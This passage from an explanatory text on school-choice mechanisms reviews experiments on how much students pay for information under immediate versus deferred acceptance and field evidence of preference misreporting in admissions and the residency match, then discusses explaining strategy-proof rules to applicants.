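In the experiment, 288 students at the University of Michigan played in groups of three for 20 rounds, with the payoffs described above. Under each rule, half of the students could learn their own value for B, and the other half could learn their rivals' values. The information was free in ten rounds. In the other ten, each student named the highest price she would pay for it, up to 15 points, and the computer drew a price at random. If the random price was lower than hers, she bought the information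 at the random price. As in a second-price auction, it is a dominant strategy to name what the information is truly worth to you. The table compares the average price students named with the prediction for risk-neutral players, in points worth one cent each.

| Information | Rule | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value for B | Immediate acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Own value for B | Deferred acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
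| Rivals' values for B | Immediate acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |
| Rivals' values for B | Deferred acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |

Information about rivals can be useful under immediate acceptance. If Ann values B at 110 and learns that both rivals do too, she may expect them to rank it first. If they do, ranking A first guarantees her A, worth 100, while ranking B first would give her 70 on average. Participants who valued B highly offered significantly more for this information under immediate acceptance, but not under deferred acceptance.

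Participants therefore responded to the difference between the rules, but they still offered about 2 cents for useless information under deferred acceptance. They may have done so without expecting to use it. Chen and He also asked participants what they would pay to learn the result of a lottery they could no longer influence, and those who offered more for this also offered more for information about the schools. People who expected their rivals to pay a lot offered more as well. Confusion also contributed, since under deferred acceptance those who misreported more often in the free rounds offered more.

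Learning about rivals did not make participants less truthful under deferred acceptance, whereas it had in Pais and Pintér's experiments. Chen and He think this is because they drew the priority lottery only after everyone had submitted a list. Participants could not be sure which schools they had no chance of getting into, so nearly every false list risked a worse placement.

### Misreporting outside the laboratory

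In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), parents misreported their preferences about as often as students did, although parents might take more care over a child's school than students do over a few euros. The parents were also no more truthful under deferred acceptance than under two rules that people can manipulate.

People also misreport their preferences when real places are at stake. Alex Rees-Jones showed in 2018 that some medical students do so in the American residency match, which uses a form of deferred acceptance to assign new doctors to hospitals. They may be getting bad advice. Guillen and Hakimov cite a report in a medical journal that advisers sometimes tell applicants to consider their chances when deciding how high to rank a program.

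Researchers usually find it hard to prove that an applicant has misreported, because they can't see her true preferences. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, found a way to identify misreports in Israeli graduate admissions in psychology, which adopted a variant of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some institutions offered places in the same program both with and without funding. Hardly anyone would rather study without the money, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher is almost certainly misreporting. Ran Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found a similar mistake among applicants to Hungarian colleges. Some listed a program at full tuition but left out the same program with a tuition waiver, which can be worth thousands of dollars.

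Many of these mistakes may be harmless. An applicant with weak grades may leave out the funded place because she expects to be rejected, and if she is right she loses nothing. In Chen and Kesten's experiment with six schools, where everyone knew all the preferences and priorities, only 47% of lists under deferred acceptance were truthful, and the share fell as participants gained experience. But almost all the lists were best responses, and 79% of the final assignments were equilibrium outcomes. In large random markets, even when nearly every applicant misreports, each may lose almost nothing, and the result may be close to the stable assignment that truthful lists would give.

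This is reassuring for a city that cares mainly about the final assignment. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses the lists to learn which schools families like, because many lists may omit a popular school. A false list is harmless only if the applicant correctly predicts that a school is closed to her. If she underestimates her chances, she can lose a funded place she would have won.

### Explaining the rule

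One way to reduce misreporting is to tell people they can't gain from it. Guillen and Hakimov (2018) found in a field experiment with top trading cycles that this advice made students more truthful if it came from a source they had reason to trust. The language models in Zhu and colleagues' study also became more truthful when reminded how rejections work.

Students can also check the advice themselves by comparing lists that differ only in the order of two neighboring schools, much as Zhang compares neighboring bids. Suppose Ann prefers A to B but has ranked B just above A. Under deferred acceptance, swapping them matters only if both schools are open to her and no school higher on her list is. In that case, she gets whichever of the two she ranked higher, so she should put A first. Any list that isn't in her true order has at least one neighboring pair the wrong way round, and she can reach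 the true order by correcting one pair at a time. Zhang recommends presenting strategy-proof rules so that people notice this comparison, without changing the rules themselves.
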